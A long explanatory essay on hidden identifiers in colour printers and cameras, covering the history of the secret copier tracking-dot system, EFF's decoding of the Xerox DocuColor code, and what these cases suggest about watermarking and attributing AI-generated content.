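# Hidden identifiers in printers and cameras, and what they teach about marking AI output

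## How a page, a photograph or a file can reveal its source

Attribution means linking an output, such as a printed page, a photograph or a passage of text, to the kind of tool, individual device, account or person that produced it. Some everyday machines make this possible without their users' knowledge. Since the early 1990s or before, many colour laser printers and copiers have printed a grid of tiny yellow tracking dots on every page, which encodes the machine's serial number and often the date and time. Since 2006, forensic examiners have matched photographs to individual cameras by the noise that each sensor leaves in its pictures. Companies that run generative AI systems now watermark text and images with signals that people cannot perceive but a detection program can find.

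An investigator usually wants to identify a person, but a page, photograph or file usually provides less than that. Tracing one sheet of paper as far as possible shows how large the difference is.

### From a serial number to a name

Someone posts an anonymous letter that accuses a local official of taking bribes, and the official wants to know who sent it. (The case is invented, but investigators can take each step.) The letter came off a colour laser printer. An examiner finds the yellow dots under magnification and decodes them to get a serial number, a date and a time, 14:32.

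The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, explained in a 2005 white paper that the dots carry no information about the user. Xerox similarly wrote in a German product sheet that its code can be used to identify the printing system that made the copy. EFF (2005) quoted the sheet in a letter to the US Secret Service.

So the serial number has to go to somebody who can look it up. Distributors typically record who bought each printer in a database that they can search by serial number. In this case the buyer is an insurance office with forty employees, all of whom can access the printer over the network.

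The office runs its printers through a Windows server. According to Microsoft's *Print Job Status* documentation, such a server can log each job's document, owner, sending computer, printer, port, size in bytes and page count. In that day's log, the investigator finds a one-page job at 14:31 from one employee's account. But a colleague could have used that employee's unlocked computer, so the investigator still needs a door record, a witness or an admission to identify who printed the page.

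The page supplied only the serial number and the time. The rest came from records that other people kept, mostly for their own purposes, and tracing fails where a record is missing or out of date. The first buyer may have resold the printer. A copy shop's printer may be traceable only to the shop. If the printer's clock is an hour slow, the time on the page will match the wrong job in the log, and nothing on the page will reveal the mistake.

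Investigators of computer intrusions face the same gap. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes between attributing an intrusion to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, an attack on a US military computer comes from a computer in Arkansas. Investigators take its network address to the internet provider, subpoena the subscriber's name, and may arrive with a search warrant at the home of an 84-year-old named Karen. Each step of the trace was correct, but it led to the owner of a computer that an attacker in Greece had taken over.

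Even when a trace leads to the right person, that person may have an innocent explanation. Forensic scientists ask separately where a trace came from, what activity left it there, and whether that activity was a crime. *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* gives the example of a knife handle, where the DNA may belong to someone who only shook hands with the attacker. Likewise, the employee at the insurance office may have printed the letter for a friend without reading it.

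### What an identifier can pick out

Typewriter examiners were tracing documents to a model or an individual machine long before colour printers existed. *A History of Forgery* quotes a 1925 New York decision that described the use of typewriting samples for comparison as "well settled" law. According to FBI (1981) guidance for investigators, the two most common requests were to identify the make and model that typed a document and to determine whether a particular typewriter had typed it. To identify the make and model, the examiner measured the letter spacing and searched a file of type styles that the FBI had collected over 50 years. To identify the individual machine, the examiner looked for damage and misalignment, such as a broken serif or a letter that sat too high.

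SWGDOC (2013), a working group that wrote standards for document examiners, uses "class characteristics" for features that place an item in a group and "individual characteristics" for features that distinguish members of that group. How useful this distinction is depends on how the items were made. Many typewriter brands bought their type from the same suppliers, so examiners often could not identify the brand from the type style. Later machines carried their letters on a removable ball or wheel. Examiners then had to identify both that part and the typewriter, and the FBI warned investigators not to expect many positive identifications.

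Computers add accounts, which sit between the device and the person. The table sets out the four levels for the outputs that matter here.

| What the identifier picks out | Printed page | Photograph | Output of an AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of tool | Make and model of printer | Camera model | AI model, and so its provider |
| One device | Serial number | Individual sensor | Seldom useful, since many users share the same servers |
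| An account | Login in the print log | Account that uploaded the file | Customer account behind the request |
| A person | Whoever sent the page to print | Whoever pressed the shutter | Whoever wrote the request |

A printer usually belongs to one household or office, so its serial number narrows the search to a few people. But millions of people may use the same AI model, so a mark that identifies only the model barely narrows the search. To narrow it further, the provider has to tie the mark to a customer. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) lists the model, its owner and the "prompter", the person who made the request, as separate possible targets of attribution. In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) describe personalised watermarks that identify the account. They consider these much less realistic for text than for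 images or video, because text leaves less room for a hidden signal.

Tracing a mark of that kind would not require a distributor or a print log. The AI provider already holds the customer list, so it could do alone what takes a manufacturer, a distributor and an employer when the source is a printer.

### Marks, traces and signed records

An embedded mark, such as a printer's tracking dots, is a signal that a maker deliberately puts into an output so that somebody can recognise its source later. An inherent trace is an unintended pattern that a device or model leaves, such as the flaw in every "e" typed on a typewriter with a chipped "e". *VIPPrint* (2021), which presents a collection of printed and scanned images for forensic research, makes the same distinction for printers, calling the two kinds extrinsic and intrinsic signatures respectively. It adds that extrinsic signatures require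 expensive changes to the device and that people can erase some of them from the paper.

A manufacturer does not have to add an inherent trace, but the trace contains no serial number to look up. An examiner can use it to identify the source only by comparing the questioned document with samples from a suspected machine or with a library of samples.

A signed record is a statement about a file's origin that travels with the file. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and a record made under it is commonly called a Content Credential. The camera or program computes a short digest of the file's contents, adds statements such as how the file was made and what edits followed, and signs all of it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has since altered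 the picture or the statements.

A successful check shows who signed the record and that nothing has changed since. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that the check does not show that the content is true. For example, a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene just as it can any other.

Susser and colleagues point out that a signature should become invalid when someone alters the file, while an AI watermark should survive the alteration. A signed record is stored beside the content, so anybody can remove it by saving the file in a form that drops it. Removing a watermark means changing the words, pixels or sound, because the watermark is part of the content itself.

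The word "fingerprint" has two meanings here, which can cause confusion. Camera examiners use it for a sensor's noise pattern, which is an inherent trace. Young and colleagues use it for a short code that a program computes from a file and compares with a database of codes from known files. A match shows that somebody has already recorded the file, or one very like it, but reveals the source only if the database also records the source.

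### Two ways to be wrong and two ways to cheat

A test for a source can produce a false match, assigning an output to a source that did not produce it, or a missed match, failing to recognise the true source. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, because an examiner who demands a stronger signal before declaring a match will make fewer false matches but miss more true ones.

The false positive rate is the share of outputs from other sources that the test wrongly assigns to the source in question. What a given rate means depends heavily on how the investigator came to the suspect. Take a camera test with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. If the police already suspect one camera and compare the photograph with that camera alone, an innocent owner runs a risk of 1 in 10,000. If they instead search a database of a million cameras, they should expect about 1,000,000 × 1/10,000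 = 100 false matches. Even if the true camera is in the database and the test finds it, it is one match among roughly 101, and any single match has about a 1% chance of being the right one. (The figures are for illustration.)

People easily misread the numbers that detectors report. An AI watermark detector typically reports a p-value, the probability that content without the watermark would show a signal at least this strong. This is not the probability that a machine wrote the text, which also depends on how common machine-written text is where the sample came from. Susser and colleagues worry about a professor who hears that an essay is 68% likely to contain AI text and concludes that the student cheated. They think courts can handle the evidence better, because experts can explain a result there and the other side can contest it.

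Unlike errors, removal and forgery are deliberate. Removal makes an identifier unreadable, while forgery puts a false one on an output from a different source. Forgery of this kind is an old practice. *A History of Forgery* describes a forger who obtains a typewriter of the right make and model and alters its keys until they reproduce the defects of somebody else's machine. Young and colleagues list damaging a reputation among the motives for false attribution. They say people may remove an identifier to use a file without restrictions or to spread doubt about its origin.

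Forging a mark can do more harm than removing one, as the anonymous letter shows. If the sender destroys the yellow dots, the investigator must look for other evidence. The sender may escape, but the missing dots don't cast suspicion on anyone else. If the sender instead prints the dots of a printer across town, the distributor looks up a genuine number and finds that printer's buyer. The buyer's print log may well contain a job at about the right time, because office printers are busy. These records are accurate, but together they make the case against an innocent person look stronger.

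Removing an identifier can harm other people once a missing identifier is treated as evidence. If people expect AI images to carry a mark, they can mistake an unmarked AI image for a photograph. If platforms instead distrust every file without a signed record, they will also suspect honest photographers whose cameras cannot create one.

Designers therefore have to decide whether to guard more against forgery or removal. Susser and colleagues say that a traditional watermark, which shows that something is authentic, should above all be hard to forge, while an AI watermark should above all be hard to remove. Putting resistance to removal first makes sense for a mark that shows only that AI produced a picture, but much less sense for one that points to a customer's account, because a forged mark can get a particular person in trouble.

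### What to ask of each system

The first concern is coverage, because a person who wants to avoid a mark can choose a tool that does not make one. With AI, that may mean a model run privately or a provider that adds no watermark. Gaps in reference collections also matter, since SWGDOC cautions that a type style missing from an examiner's library may be indistinguishable from the one on the page. An apparent match to a single style can therefore mislead.

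Reliability means the rates of false positives and false negatives after ordinary handling, such as photocopying a page, cropping or compressing a photograph, or rewriting text. Error rates measured on clean laboratory samples may be a poor guide to these. Reliability also includes resistance to deliberate removal and to forgery, and a system can be much better at resisting one than the other.

Young and colleagues classify watermarks by who can read them. Only a limited group can read private watermarks, trusted parties such as journalists may read restricted ones under licence, and anyone can read public ones. Secrecy makes attacks harder, but it also prevents an accused person from checking the result. If anyone can use the detector, an attacker can keep trying to remove the mark until the detector no longer finds it. Most AI watermarks are also open to forgery, because the detector contains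 the same secret key that creates the mark, and anyone who obtains that key can forge the mark. Signed records avoid this because the public key can check a signature but cannot make one.

Whether users know about an identifier affects both its usefulness and its fairness. A counterfeiter who has never heard of tracking dots will not try to defeat them, but neither will the writer of a lawful anonymous pamphlet, who might have bought a different printer if the manufacturer had mentioned the dots before the sale.

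A printer puts the same serial number on a counterfeit banknote as on a political leaflet, and the same database can link either one to a name. Function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than the one that justified it, therefore needs no new technology. In 2005, EFF complained that no law confined the printer code to counterfeiting cases and that outsiders could not verify that this was its only use. Limits can come from a statute, from a company's policy on which requests it answers, or from deleting records. If a distributor deletes its sales data after a year, the serial number on an older printer no longer leads to a buyer.

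## The secret agreement to mark colour copies, 1980s to 2004

In 1971 activists raided a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to news organisations. The FBI asked Xerox for help. Xerox worked out that the copies came from its model 660 and handed over a list of customers who leased one. Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper* reports that the company then "decided at the very highest level" to go no further. More than 200 agents worked on the case, but the FBI never prosecuted anyone for the raid.

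Xerox could identify the model of copier that had made a copy, but not the individual machine, and it was free to stop helping. By the mid-1990s, police could trace a colour copy to the individual copier, and the manufacturers ran an ongoing service for looking up machines.

Much of what outsiders know about that service comes from American files. EFF asked ten federal agencies for records about printer dots, and in December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes, released letters, minutes and faxes. O'Huiginn's *Tracking dots in printers* combines these with European Union documents to reconstruct the system's history.

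### A threat to banknotes and a threat to sales

In 1985 a US National Academies report warned that good colour copiers would become much more common within five years. Police could then face an "intractable enforcement problem", according to the summary in the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations from Previous National Materials Advisory Board Reports*. A counterfeiter with a printing press has to make a great many notes to recover the cost of the equipment. The National Academies' *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) explains that these large print runs usually gave the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, enough notes to trace the source. An office worker with access to a colour copier has no equipment to pay for and can make as few as five notes.

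The same 1993 report put the value of counterfeit US notes from office copiers at $1 million in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992. These sums were modest, and the central banks worried more about how fast they were growing. *ACD Steering Committee Meeting*, minutes circulated by Ferguson (1995), reports that criminals passed $23 million in counterfeit notes within the United States in fiscal year 1995 up to July, and that 88% of this was of foreign origin.

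In January 1993 the central banks of the G-10, a group of rich industrial countries, joined with European banknote printers and Australia to form Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2). Armand, the French banknote official who chaired its steering committee, summarised its work in a letter to Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve (Armand 1995). At the Bank of Japan's suggestion, the group worked with the Japanese copier manufacturers, whose trade association was the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA). JBMA members made every colour copier in the world at the time, so an agreement with one association could cover the whole market.

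Armand told Greenspan that the JBMA had "voluntarily" developed a system for tracing counterfeits to a specific copier. O'Huiginn doubts that the manufacturers had much choice, and thinks they feared that governments would otherwise regulate colour copying or shut the industry down. The letter gives some support for this. The steering committee believed that countries might eventually need laws to block imports of copiers and scanners that lacked adequate anti-counterfeiting systems, and had appointed a group of experts to study the legal issues. According to Ferguson's minutes, SSG-2 had also proposed that each country review possible legislation, and the US Treasury's lawyers would do so.

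However, both documents date from July 1995, when the tracing system was already running. They show that the manufacturers had reason to fear regulation by then, but not that this fear led to the tracing codes. The evidence for the earlier period is second-hand. *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* (Canton, 2008), a newspaper column that US officials passed around by email, attributed the codes to countries' reluctance to allow sales of untraceable laser printers. Anzuoni cites industry insiders who said US officials had made clear that machines without traceable marks could be difficult to sell in the US.

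The manufacturers could refuse requests from central banks. SSG-2 also wanted copiers to detect special fibres in banknote paper by microwave, but the JBMA resisted because its members had no experience with microwave technology in copiers. The central banks responded by planning to send a delegation to Japan. Three years later, the copiers still had no fibre detector. A tracing code was a much smaller request because a colour copier can print dots with the toner it already has. That may be one reason the documents record no similar dispute over it.

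### When the marking began

Popular histories often credit Xerox and Canon with developing the dots in the mid-1980s. Anzuoni gives the same period but names Fuji-Xerox, a Japanese-American joint venture, and adds that Japan was the first country to require the codes. He cites no source for either claim. Canton wrote in 2008 that the technology was "nearly 20 years" old, which would put its origin at the end of the 1980s. *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), a set of presentation slides, says only that the Secret Service "may have" negotiated the practice with manufacturers as early as the 1980s.

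O'Huiginn concludes that the tracing system seems to have started operating in 1993. SSG-2 began that year, but Armand's letter gives no starting date for the tracing system, only evidence that it was working by 21 July 1995.

The two dates may refer to different things. A single company could have put codes on its own copiers in the 1980s and looked them up itself whenever the police asked. A shared system also required the manufacturers to supply information to a common decoder and police in many countries to know whom to contact, so it could easily have come several years later. This sequence would also fit Armand's account, in which the manufacturers developed the tracing system and the central banks supported it. The central banks' group has since denied developing the feature.

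More than one kind of code may also have been in use. In a letter to the Secret Service, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) discussed an upgrade to BITMAP, the tracing system's decoding software, then said that the "Add-Dot tracing system" had not changed. It did not explain how the two differed. Neither this letter nor Armand's describes the mark on the page, so the evidence linking BITMAP to the yellow dots comes from later accounts such as O'Huiginn's.

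### From a forged note to a copier

Denmark's central bank received the latest version of BITMAP on a floppy disk in June 1998. To check a suspicious banknote, an examiner would have put it on an ordinary flatbed scanner connected to a PC and run the software. The JBMA recommended a computer with Windows 3.1 and at least 32 megabytes of memory.

According to O'Huiginn, each manufacturer sent the JBMA a list of its codes every year, and the association compiled these for the police. The software then appears to have identified only the manufacturer. But the JBMA's draft distribution rules, which the Bureau of Engraving and Printing forwarded to the Secret Service, described software that would identify "the specific color copying machine". Identifying a specific machine most likely took both the software and a call to the manufacturer. Stone (1998) wrote in *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting*,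 a summary of SSG-2's work over the previous two years, that manufacturers would "continue to provide assistance in identifying specific copiers" free of charge.

The examiner would therefore have turned to the contact list that came with the disk. Each company that sold colour copiers named a contact person, and the JBMA updated the list once a year. O'Huiginn mentions Canon, Xerox and Konica among the companies with a contact. The contact looked up the individual machine, and the police could then start searching sales and user records to trace the serial number to a person.

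Getting replies from manufacturers was a weak point. A police force could decode a note in minutes and then have to wait for a company in another country to answer. The minutes of SSG-2's June 1998 meeting in Stockholm, circulated by the Bank for International Settlements (1998), include a reminder to report problems in "getting information" from any individual manufacturer. By then the Bureau of Engraving and Printing had already told the Secret Service to contact the JBMA with complaints about slow responses.

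Under the JBMA's draft rules, only a country's central bank or central police headquarters could request the software. The association would check the request with SSG-2's secretary or that country's embassy in Japan, and send a disk only after receiving payment. Each country got one master set and named a custodian, who promised to keep a register of any copies and to prevent criminals from obtaining them.

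The rules were much looser once a government had the software. Each government could decide whether to pass it on to other agencies, and the JBMA said the consequences were not its concern. The drafts describe the software's purpose as tracing counterfeit copies, but the custodian's promise does not limit its use to banknotes.

The system cost very little to run. The JBMA paid for everything until 1997, when it proposed charging each country 500,000 yen for the new version and 200,000 yen for later upgrades. It forecast spending about 29 million yen (roughly $240,000 at the time) over six years to serve 30 countries. The manufacturers were to contribute 500,000 yen each, for a total of 5 million yen, which implies that there were only ten of them. O'Huiginn found no evidence that elected officials had ever weighed the system's advantages and disadvantages, and its small budget gave them little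 reason to.

By 1998, according to O'Huiginn, 23 countries were receiving the disks. The *Distribution list of the Tracing System* for that year includes the central banks of Latvia, Denmark, Austria, Mexico, Switzerland, Germany, Cyprus and Australia. The disks went to the Royal Gendarmerie in Morocco, the national police in South Korea, and the document and handwriting section of the criminal police laboratory in Norway. In 2005, EFF asked how an anonymous author could be sure that foreign governments were not also reading the codes. Several foreign police forces had by then had the software for at least seven years.

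### Europol and the move beyond banknotes

Under the arrangement, each country had to decode the marks on its own counterfeit notes and contact the manufacturers itself. Europol, the European Union's police agency, set out to centralise this work. O'Huiginn quotes a Europol report from 2000 that describes progress on a "bitmap register" of counterfeit money from traceable colour copiers. O'Huiginn also reports that in 2003 Europol persuaded the Council of the European Union, where member governments meet, to fund a BITMAP intelligence centre.

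The centre's database was to hold decoded codes together with "personal data of companies and persons related with the bitmap subject". Member states were to contribute all the BITMAP data they already had, as far as their national laws allowed. The manufacturer's records could connect a page to a copier. With a shared database, police could also find that two forgeries from different countries came from the same machine, and could link that machine to people another force had already investigated.

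The ministers probably did not understand what they were paying for. The passage O'Huiginn quotes from the Council document describes BITMAP as "based on an identification of offset processes". Offset printing transfers ink from a plate on a press. Colour copiers work differently, so a reader of that passage would have had no reason to suspect that ordinary office machines were marking every page.

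The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2005/511/JHA* (2005) made Europol the central office for combating euro counterfeiting. But by 2007, O'Huiginn reports, Europol was handling more BITMAP requests about documents than about forged euros.

This is the clearest sign of function creep in the system's history, but it is hard to tell how serious it was because O'Huiginn gives neither the number of requests nor the kinds of document involved. If most of the documents were forged passports or tickets, the police were still using the codes against forgery, and many people who accept the tracing of counterfeit money would probably accept that too. Tracing political leaflets or leaked memos would be a much greater departure, and O'Huiginn cites no such case at Europol. Still, SSG-2's mandate covered only banknotes, and there appears to have been no public debate before the police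 began tracing other papers.

The American assurances also allowed wider use of the marks than they first appear to. In 2004 a Secret Service counterfeiting specialist said that the government obtained information from marked documents only in the case of "a criminal act". That phrase would cover any crime committed with a printed page, although EFF, which quoted the remark in its request for records, took it to mean counterfeiting investigations.

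Europol said in 2009 that its service gave countries "swift and relevant information" about counterfeiters' equipment. It offered to decode the marks itself and to train national police. O'Huiginn found training events in Brussels, Lisbon and Romania, and a plan for the BKA, Germany's federal police, to teach the advanced course. The service also extended beyond the European Union. Czech police experts named Ukraine and Turkey among the most frequent requesters, and Europol instructors helped train Russian police.

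### How many counterfeiters it caught

Stone's 1998 summary called the tracing system "a success" and said that police forces in several countries had used it to solve crimes or convict counterfeiters. He named no cases and gave no number of traces, arrests or convictions. O'Huiginn also judges that the system worked, and offers as evidence that 23 countries were receiving the software. That figure reflects demand from police forces and central banks, but it doesn't measure what they achieved with the software.

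The JBMA went further in its 1997 proposal to charge for the software, claiming that it had proved effective in preventing counterfeiting on colour copiers. The association was asking for money at the time, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the secrecy of the system. A secret code can help to catch counterfeiters afterwards, but it cannot deter a first attempt by people who don't know it exists.

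Another remark suggests that police used the software rather little. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing reported that SSG-2 considered the proposed fees reasonable given "the limited usage of the software". This may mean that examiners ran it on few notes, or only that few organisations had it. Either meaning suggests that the software was not solving large numbers of crimes.

According to *Counterfeit Currency, Technology and the Manufacture*, US authorities made 37 arrests over notes from inkjet and laser printers in 1995 and 4,500 in 2000. These figures do not show how many of the investigations began with a code. Inkjet printers did not carry the dots, as *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* points out, and many more people owned a printer in 2000 than in 1995. The figures do show that printer counterfeiting became a far larger problem while the tracing system was in use. SSG-2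 had foreseen this. Armand warned in 1995 that scanners connected to personal computers could become a greater threat than copiers.

To assess the system properly, we would need to know how many notes the examiners scanned, how many of the codes led to a machine and then to a buyer, how often the police had no other lead, and how often a code led to the wrong person. Stone's claim that the system helped in some cases is plausible, but without these figures there is no basis for saying that it caught many counterfeiters or that its benefits justified marking everyone's pages.

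### Copiers that refuse to copy money

While the tracing system was in use, SSG-2 was developing a defence that identified nobody. Central banks would print a common mark on their notes, and copiers that detected the mark would not copy them. The Japanese company Omron developed the detector for the JBMA. The hidden form of the mark is generally thought to be the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings that a computer scientist noticed on banknotes in 2002.

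Stone reported that the JBMA had agreed to put the detectors in every new line of colour laser copiers that went into production after 1 January 1997. Countries outside SSG-2 could license a second version of the mark, and eight had done so by 1998.

The EURion pattern is on the banknote, so the copier has to react only when somebody tries to copy money. The pattern leaves no information about who copied a leaflet or a letter, and police cannot later use it for another purpose by keeping better records. It also stops a casual counterfeiter before there is a forged note to investigate. A tracing code, by contrast, has to be on every page, because a copier without a banknote detector cannot tell which pages the police will later want to trace.

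But refusal has weaknesses that tracing does not. Armand noted that central banks would have to redesign their notes, and that people might find a way around the mark if they learned what it did. Copiers that predate the detectors will still copy marked notes, and the method cannot stop forgeries of documents that carry no mark. A central bank that wanted to catch counterfeiters as well as stop them therefore had reason to want both systems.

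SSG-2 then hired the American company Digimarc to develop a digital watermark for banknotes that scanners, printers and image-editing software could recognise. The project became public in January 2004. The *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request* includes a press release of 9 January from SSG-2, by then renamed the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, and one from the software company Adobe a day later about the anti-counterfeiting technology in its product. A Federal Reserve official had already sent an email titled "Cat's out of the bag". The tracing codes stayed out of the news until October, when a Dutch journalist reported that railway police were using them to hunt for ticket forgers.

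## How outsiders found and read the printer code, 2004 to 2008

The Dutch inquiry came to light in October 2004, when Ed Kraszewski, a spokesman for the national police agency KLPD, told the online magazine Webwereld that officers traced printouts to individual printers through the chain of sellers, and that the method had worked before. He gave no details of these successes, according to *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004), an article from EDRi, an association of European digital rights groups. Anonymous sources told Webwereld that the railway police were investigating a gang that might be forging tickets on a large scale.

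The case that brought the dots into the news did not involve banknotes. On 27 October members of the Dutch parliament asked the economics minister to publish a list of the manufacturers involved, explain why the feature was secret, and say how he was encouraging the companies to tell the public.

On 22 November the American magazine PC World published a fuller account, *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents* (Tuohey, 2004). In it, Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, compared the dots to a license plate. Crean said a chip near the laser adds them just before the page prints, and Tuohey warned that anyone who tried to disable it would probably break the printer. Crean also explained how to see the dots with a blue LED light and a magnifier.

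Crean said that Xerox had developed the first version itself about 20 years earlier, because several countries were uneasy about letting it sell colour machines there. This supports the mid-1980s date in popular histories, though it is only one employee's recollection.

The secret had leaked before. Weinstein (1999), in *"Copier" IDs Coming Soon to Consumer Printers?*, told readers of the PRIVACY Forum mailing list that Xerox had confirmed that colour copies and prints contained invisible identifiers. Few people seem to have noticed, and when American newspapers took up the story in 2005, they traced it to PC World.

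### Collecting pages from strangers

Tuohey's article prompted EFF to investigate. Its staff printed eight test sheets on machines at print shops in San Francisco. They first examined the sheets with a microscope, then found that Crean's blue light and a magnifying glass were enough. Yellow toner absorbs blue light, so the dots look black against the paper.

EFF found that Xerox printers repeated a pattern of dots, in a rectangle half an inch by one inch, over the whole printed side of the page. Canon's dots did not fit a rectangle, and EFF had no method for analysing them. It guessed that each column of the Xerox pattern was a binary number, with a dot for 1 and a gap for 0. It published one complete pattern from a Xerox DocuColor 12 in a FedEx Kinko's shop, but could not interpret the numbers without the printer's serial number to compare them with, and feared that they might be encrypted.

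EFF therefore asked volunteers to print the test sheets on any colour laser printer or copier they could use, and to send them in with the machine's configuration page, which often gives its serial number. Seth Schoen, the EFF technologist who led the work, told Tom's Hardware that several hundred sets arrived from about 100 models (*Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*). Two volunteers, Patrick Murphy and Joel Alwen, transcribed dots into text files so that the team could compare pages without having to read the dots off paper. In *Watermarks in Color Laserjet Printers*, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang described how he had rebuilt a cheap scanner to shine blue light, which made the dots on a full page easy to read.

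Schoen told Musgrove (2005, *Sleuths Crack Tracking Code Discovered in Color Printers*) that EFF gave the samples to an intern, Robert Lee, to decode, and that he came back with the results in about a week. The project cost less than $1,000. On 13 October 2005 EFF posted a guide to the DocuColor code and a program that reads it.

### Why comparing pages was enough

The team printed the same page repeatedly on one printer, and Schoen noticed that the right-hand part of the grid stayed the same while other parts changed in small steps. A number that stays fixed on one machine but differs between machines is probably a serial number, which a configuration page can confirm, and one that rises by one every minute and returns to zero after 59 is the minutes reading of a clock. The team didn't need to open a printer or obtain a document from Xerox to work this out.

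This worked because Xerox had hidden the code without encrypting it. If the printer had encrypted the serial number and time together under a secret key, pages printed a minute apart would have carried patterns that looked unrelated, and comparing hundreds of pages would have taught the team almost nothing. The Secret Service could still have read the code with the key.

Encrypting the serial number alone would have protected users less. Every page from one machine would carry the same unreadable block, so an outsider could still tell that two leaflets came from the same printer, even without knowing which one.

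### Reading a serial number from the dots

The grid has 15 columns and 8 rows. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, the top row and the leftmost column serve only to check for misreading. That leaves 14 columns of seven positions each. From top to bottom, the positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a column's value is the sum of the positions that have dots. A column can hold any number from 0 to 127, enough for two decimal digits.

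A DocuColor serial number has six or eight digits, which the printer stores two at a time in columns 14, 13, 12 and 11, reading from right to left. For the serial number 00654321, these columns hold 00, 65, 43 and 21. Since 65 is 64 + 1, column 13 has dots in the rows for 64 and 1. Column 12 has dots in the rows for 32, 8, 2 and 1, which add up to 43, and column 11 has dots in the rows for 16, 4 and 1, which add up to 21.

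Every column must contain an odd number of dots, a rule called odd parity. The printer adds a dot in the top row of any column that would otherwise have an even number. The columns for 00, 65 and 43 have zero, two and four dots, so each gets one more, while the column for 21 already has three and gets none.

| Row | Column 11 | Column 12 | Column 13 | Column 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | | ● | ● | ● |
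| 64 | | | ● | |
| 32 | | ● | | |
| 16 | ● | | | |
| 8 | | ● | | |
| 4 | ● | | | |
| 2 | | ● | | |
| 1 | ● | ● | ● | |
| **Value** | **21** | **43** | **65** | **00** |

EFF's *DocuColor pattern interpretation* (2005), the program that accompanied the guide, reads the minute from column 2, the hour from column 5, and the day, month and year from columns 6, 7 and 8. It prints the value of column 15 without interpreting it, because EFF did not know what it meant. It ignores columns 3, 4, 9 and 10. The year has only two digits, so EFF had to guess the century, and the program treats 70 to 99 as 1970 to 1999.

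These rules also decode the pattern from EFF's visit to the Kinko's shop, which EFF had published without being able to read it. Column 5 gives the hour as 12 and column 2 gives the minute as 50, while columns 6, 7 and 8 give the day, month and year as 21, 6 and 5. According to its own clock, the shop's printer made the page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005. Columns 14 to 11 hold 21, 05, 28 and 57, which gives the serial number 21052857, or 052857 if that model used only six digits.

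### Finding a misread dot

Yellow dots are easy to miss on paper, and stray toner can look like a dot, so the top row and leftmost column guard against misreadings. The leftmost column adds a dot to any of the seven lower rows that would otherwise have an even number of dots.

Suppose an examiner overlooks the dot in column 12 that is worth 8. The column then reads as 35 instead of 43, and the serial number comes out as 00653521, which may belong to another printer. But column 12 now has four dots instead of five, so it fails the parity check. The row for 8 is also missing a dot, so it fails too. The failed row and column cross at one position, and the examiner corrects the reading by adding a dot there. EFF's program does this automatically.

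If two dots in different rows and columns are misread, two rows and two columns fail their checks. These rows and columns cross in four places, and the checks cannot show which pair of dots is wrong. The program then warns that it could not correct the errors. The same grid is repeated all over the page, so an examiner can try another copy, which may be cleaner.

The top row has to be an exception to the odd rule. Each of the fifteen columns has an odd number of dots, so the total is odd. Each of the seven lower rows also has an odd number, so their combined total is odd too. The number of dots in the top row is the difference between these two odd totals, which is always even.

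Some errors pass every check. A second copy of the anonymous letter, printed at 14:33 instead of 14:32, would have one more dot in its minute column, because 33 is encoded as 32 + 1. That dot would change the parity of its column and its row, so the check dot for each would change, as would the dot at the top of the leftmost column. The two grids would differ in only four of their 120 positions, at the corners of a small rectangle, and both would be valid. Someone is very unlikely to misread exactly those four positions by accident.

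A forger could change the dots on purpose. Parity involves no secret, so anyone with EFF's guide can work out the correct checks for any serial number and time. EFF had warned in its earlier paper that malicious people who understood the code could misuse it. The guide let printer owners see what their machines were adding to each page, but forgers could also use it to decide what to print. Encryption alone would not have prevented forgery, because a forger could have copied the whole pattern from one of the target's own pages.

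### Counterfeit money and anonymous leaflets

EFF announced its results in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, in which its lawyer Lee Tien compared political and religious leaflets to *samizdat*, the underground publications of the Soviet Union. Tien argued that people who produce such leaflets depend on the anonymity of paper, and that the dots make dissenters easier to find. The government could identify the buyer of a printer without getting a court order or telling anyone.

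The Secret Service's spokesman, Eric Zahren, told Musgrove that the marks were strictly a measure against counterfeiting. He said in Bray's Boston Globe column *Privacy worries?* that the share of counterfeit currency produced on copiers and printers had risen from 1% to 56% in ten years. He added that people had to worry about the dots only if they had done something illegal.

Zahren's figures give the Secret Service a good reason to want printers to be traceable, but they do not show that the dots worked. Musgrove could not find out whether the codes had ever led to an arrest. Zahren's reassurance about illegal activity also depends on what a government treats as a crime, and EFF was thinking of countries where a leaflet can be illegal. Danny O'Brien, EFF's international outreach coordinator, later gave the example of leaflets that the Chinese authorities dislike.

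Bray also doubted that the police would bother to inspect printed pages, since billions come out of printers every day. He thought they might examine a ransom note or a death threat, but that the origin of most documents is obvious. This is a fair answer to the fear that the police read every page. But EFF was worried about an official who already wants to find the author of a single leaflet, and reading one grid takes a few minutes. Bray conceded this risk with his own example of a Cuban who prints religious tracts on the office printer.

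Crean told EFF that Xerox handled each Secret Service request separately and identified machines only for suspected currency, not for letters or pamphlets. If Xerox kept to this policy, it gave users more protection than the Secret Service's own statements did. But Xerox could change the policy without telling anyone, and it did not bind Canon or the distributors. The Dutch police were already using the marks to look for forged train tickets.

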